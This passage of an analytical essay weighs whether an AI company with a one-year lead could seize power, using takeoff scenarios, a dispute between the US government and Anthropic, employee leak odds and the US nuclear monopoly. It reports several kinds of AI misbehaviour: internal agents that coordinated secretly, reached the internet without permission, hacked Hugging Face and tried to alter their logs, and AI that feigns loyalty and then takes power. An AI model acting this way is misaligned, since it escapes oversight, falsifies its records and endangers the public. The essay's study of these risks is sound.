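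The argument is strongest if a few people also have far better AI than everyone else, because others with equally good AI could stop them. Rising costs, automated research or a government decision to merge AI projects could leave one or two developers at the frontier. Inside a company, the chief executive could demand a version without safeguards, and automation would replace the researchers who now need access to the same models. Forethought acknowledges some evidence against the trend towards fewer developers. In Epoch AI's data, four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty did between then and early 2025.

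### Which parts need a fast takeoff

| What the plotters need | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI in place of soldiers and officials | Armies and ministries may not have installed it yet | Institutions have years to install it |
| Secret loyalties | Easier to hide, because auditors' own AI is far behind | Harder to hide, because rivals' AI can help look for them |
| Sole access to the strongest AI | Likely for a time | Unlikely unless a government merges the developers or one of them keeps its methods secret for years |

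Heads of state and generals could benefit from a slow takeoff because they can order AI for institutions they already run and don't need better AI than anyone else. A company executive usually has no such authority and would depend much more on a large capability lead.

A fast takeoff could provide that lead. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring as much progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research as three years did at recent rates. If that happened, a company four months ahead would have an advantage like the one ChatGPT had over GPT-2.

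But a fast takeoff might leave the plotters with few robots to command. Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI: giving one person too much authority over it, planting secret loyalties in it, hacking it, or secretly building a private force. Only the private force would work if the army had not already adopted autonomous weapons. The most dangerous sequence may be a slow period in which armies automate, followed by a sudden acceleration of AI progress inside one company.

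### A company with a one-year lead

Suppose a company's AI matches skilled professionals at all work done on a computer, and its nearest rival needs another year to catch up. This would be an unusually long lead, since the top American companies were typically weeks apart in 2026. If the company ran five million AI workers, which is towards the low end of what Chan and colleagues think OpenAI's chips could support, and they worked all 8,760 hours of the year, they would put in as many hours as about 25 million full-time human workers.

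Renting out all five million AI workers at $20 an hour would bring in about $880 billion a year. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company today earns as much as 1 per cent of world output, and this one would come close. But customers would have to reorganise very quickly to use so much extra labour, and prices would fall once the rival caught up. Any hours the AI workers spent on research or hacking for the company would also reduce its rental income.

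Persuasion would take fewer workers. The company could assign 1,000 workers to each of the 535 members of the US Congress using only about a tenth of its workforce. Each team could study a member's voters and donors, draft bills and offer help with re-election. The company could also train the AI that millions of people consult for advice to slightly favour the company's interests. Nobody knows how well this would work, because people may already be fairly good at resisting persuasion, and opponents would have capable AI of their own. But the company might not need to win many arguments, since delaying a new law by a few months would give it more time to use its lead.

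Hacking would bring quicker results. The company could steal its rivals' research, spoil their training runs and look for weaknesses in military networks. This would do a lot of damage, but it would not necessarily give the company control. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there have been few cyberattacks with very large effects, even in wars involving countries with the best hackers. Breaking into an army's computers would let the company control its forces only if machines did most of the fighting.

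The AI workers could also design drones and missile defences within months. The company would still need somewhere to test them and somebody to make them, and large orders for explosives would attract attention.

By the end of the year, the company might be the richest in the world and know most of its competitors' secrets. It would still have no police, courts or territory. Its data centres would be at known addresses and would need electricity and spare parts from other firms. Its best chance of ruling would probably be to work through people who already command force, either by helping a head of state take more power or by supplying AI that the army came to depend on.

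### Disputes between governments and AI companies

The company's home government is the most obvious obstacle, since it can cut off the electricity and arrest the managers. In June 2026, the US government restrained an AI company without going that far, when its export order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer on the same day.

Another dispute concerned what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic allowed national security work but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to accept any lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion:

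| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth declares Claude a "significant supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts disagreed about them. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security from the company's products. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the same judge blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors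 from doing any business with the company.

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse wrote in November that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

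Neither side could force the other to give in. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but the government still did not get Claude without the two restrictions. The government was in the stronger position because it could buy AI from other companies. If Anthropic had been a year ahead of those companies, its refusal would have mattered much more.

The two uses that Anthropic refused, autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, are also among those that would most help a head of state stage a coup. A company can therefore act as a check on its government by refusing such uses. A government that can overrule any company can protect the country from an AI company, but it can also remove this check on its own president.

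Legal power may also work too slowly. Officials acted against Anthropic within days, but the appeals court's decision came almost seven months after the company's refusal. By then, more than half of a one-year lead would have passed. MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought calculate that if events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

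Officials also have to know that something is wrong. Chan and colleagues find that existing rules do not require companies to report enough about how they use AI in their own research. A government would be in an even worse position if it relied on the leading company's AI to inspect that company. Buying AI from several independent developers would help if their models were good enough to find what the leading company was hiding.

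### Rivals, staff and factories

Rivals can limit the leader's power without fully matching it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. A developer at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one only slightly behind. On this view, a developer needs a large lead to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, and rivals can prevent such a lead by stealing the developer's model. Experts generally rate AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means withstanding top-priority attacks by the most capable governments. Reaching security level 4 or 5 would probably take more than a few months.

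A foreign government that expected to lose its independence could also sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them. Missiles could start a nuclear war, though, so the leader might reasonably doubt that anyone would use them. The leader could also use its AI to improve its own security and attack its rivals' systems first. A rival with an equally good model is a check only if it opposes the leader, and two companies might instead both help the same president.

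Employees are a check because a plot that involves many people is hard to hide. If each of n people independently has a probability p of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − p)^n

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it, a team of 100 has about a 13 per cent chance of keeping it, compared with 90 per cent for a group of five. Automating AI research reduces the number of people who know, so a company that replaces its researchers to save money also loses people who might have spoken out.

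AI could take over some of this role. Forethought recommends training it to obey the law, to refuse to plant secret loyalties and to alert several independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup. The company would also need to divide control of its training process among different human teams. While the company still depended on its engineers, an executive who tried to remove these protections would need some of the engineers to cooperate. The protections would be much harder to set up after the engineers had left, because the executive might be the only person able to do it.

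Building factories would also slow the company down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. If a new factory takes two years to build, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, a one-year lead will end before the factory opens.

Defenders of the coup argument can reply that seizing a government takes far less force than winning a war. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters persuaded other forces not to intervene. A company could also convert a factory that already makes general-purpose robots, or take control of machines the army has bought. Slow production therefore protects foreign countries more than it protects the company's own government.

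### Losing control of the AI

A lead in AI gives a group power only if the AI does what the group wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that rapid progress makes this less likely. Safety researchers learn from studying each generation of AI and can use it in their work. If progress becomes twice as fast, they have half as long with each generation before a more capable one replaces it. Rapid progress also makes the leading group less likely to stop when it finds a problem, because it could lose its lead by stopping.

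Chan and colleagues describe an incident that shows how a developer can lose control of AI agents. OpenAI had set about 1,200 internal agents to work separately on tests of hacking ability. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. A group planning a coup would have to give much more capable AI at least as much freedom, while hiding the plan from most of the people who could supervise the AI.

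This risk might discourage some plotters, as 80,000 Hours suggests, but only if they noticed it. Forethought points out that AI with its own aims could pretend to be loyal, help a group seize power and then take power from the group. The objection therefore casts more doubt on a lasting dictatorship by a few people than on a coup. Either outcome would be a disaster for the public.

A one-year lead could also make the AI safer, because the company could test it for six months and still be ahead. But that would leave it only six months to use its advantage. The company could accept the delay if it expected its rival to be equally careful, but it might cut the testing short if it feared the rival would be reckless.

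Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that countries should not race to build human-level AI, citing the danger of losing control and their doubts about dominance. They describe the choice with scores, where higher is better and only the order matters.

| A country's choice | Its score if the rival holds back | Its score if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, according to supporters of racing | 4 | 2 |
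| Race, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 1 |

Supporters of racing think it is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing while the rival holds back from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. They lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1, because such a race makes catastrophe more likely. With these payoffs, racing is still better than holding back if the rival races, and no worse if the rival holds back.

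Their conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that a country can influence what its rival does. They argue that restraint makes rivals less afraid, and that agreements with inspections and penalties could make racing unattractive. They also acknowledge that losing control of AI might be worse than losing the race. In that case, the 1 could fall below 0, and holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that raced.

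### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It also had by far the largest economy. During those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The United States and its allies responded by flying in food and coal. Soviet leaders also rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control.

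One reason was that the United States had very few bombs, about 13 in mid-1947 and 50 a year later. They could have destroyed Soviet cities but might not have stopped the Soviet army from occupying Western Europe. Using them would also have killed huge numbers of people in a country that had been an ally until 1945. A threat is of limited use in bargaining when few people expect the government to carry it out, particularly over an issue like who governs Poland.

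A lead in AI could be more useful than a lead in atomic weapons. AI might improve itself and hold back its owner's rivals, while a bomb couldn't design a better bomb or sabotage the Soviet nuclear programme. A company could also use AI to steal files or influence officials for months before anyone noticed, whereas nobody can use an atomic bomb secretly or gradually. The coup argument concerns leaders who no longer need the cooperation of many people, unlike President Truman, who depended on thousands of people to build the bombs and fly the planes and had to face voters in 1948.

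Another difference makes dominance harder today. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate in 1948, while several countries now do.

The US nuclear monopoly shows that even a four-year lead in nuclear weapons does not automatically give a country control over others. It is weaker evidence about what a more ruthless leader could have done, because Truman never seriously tried to use the bomb to dominate the world. It is also poor evidence about whether an AI company could carry out a coup at home, because the company would not have to defeat a foreign army.
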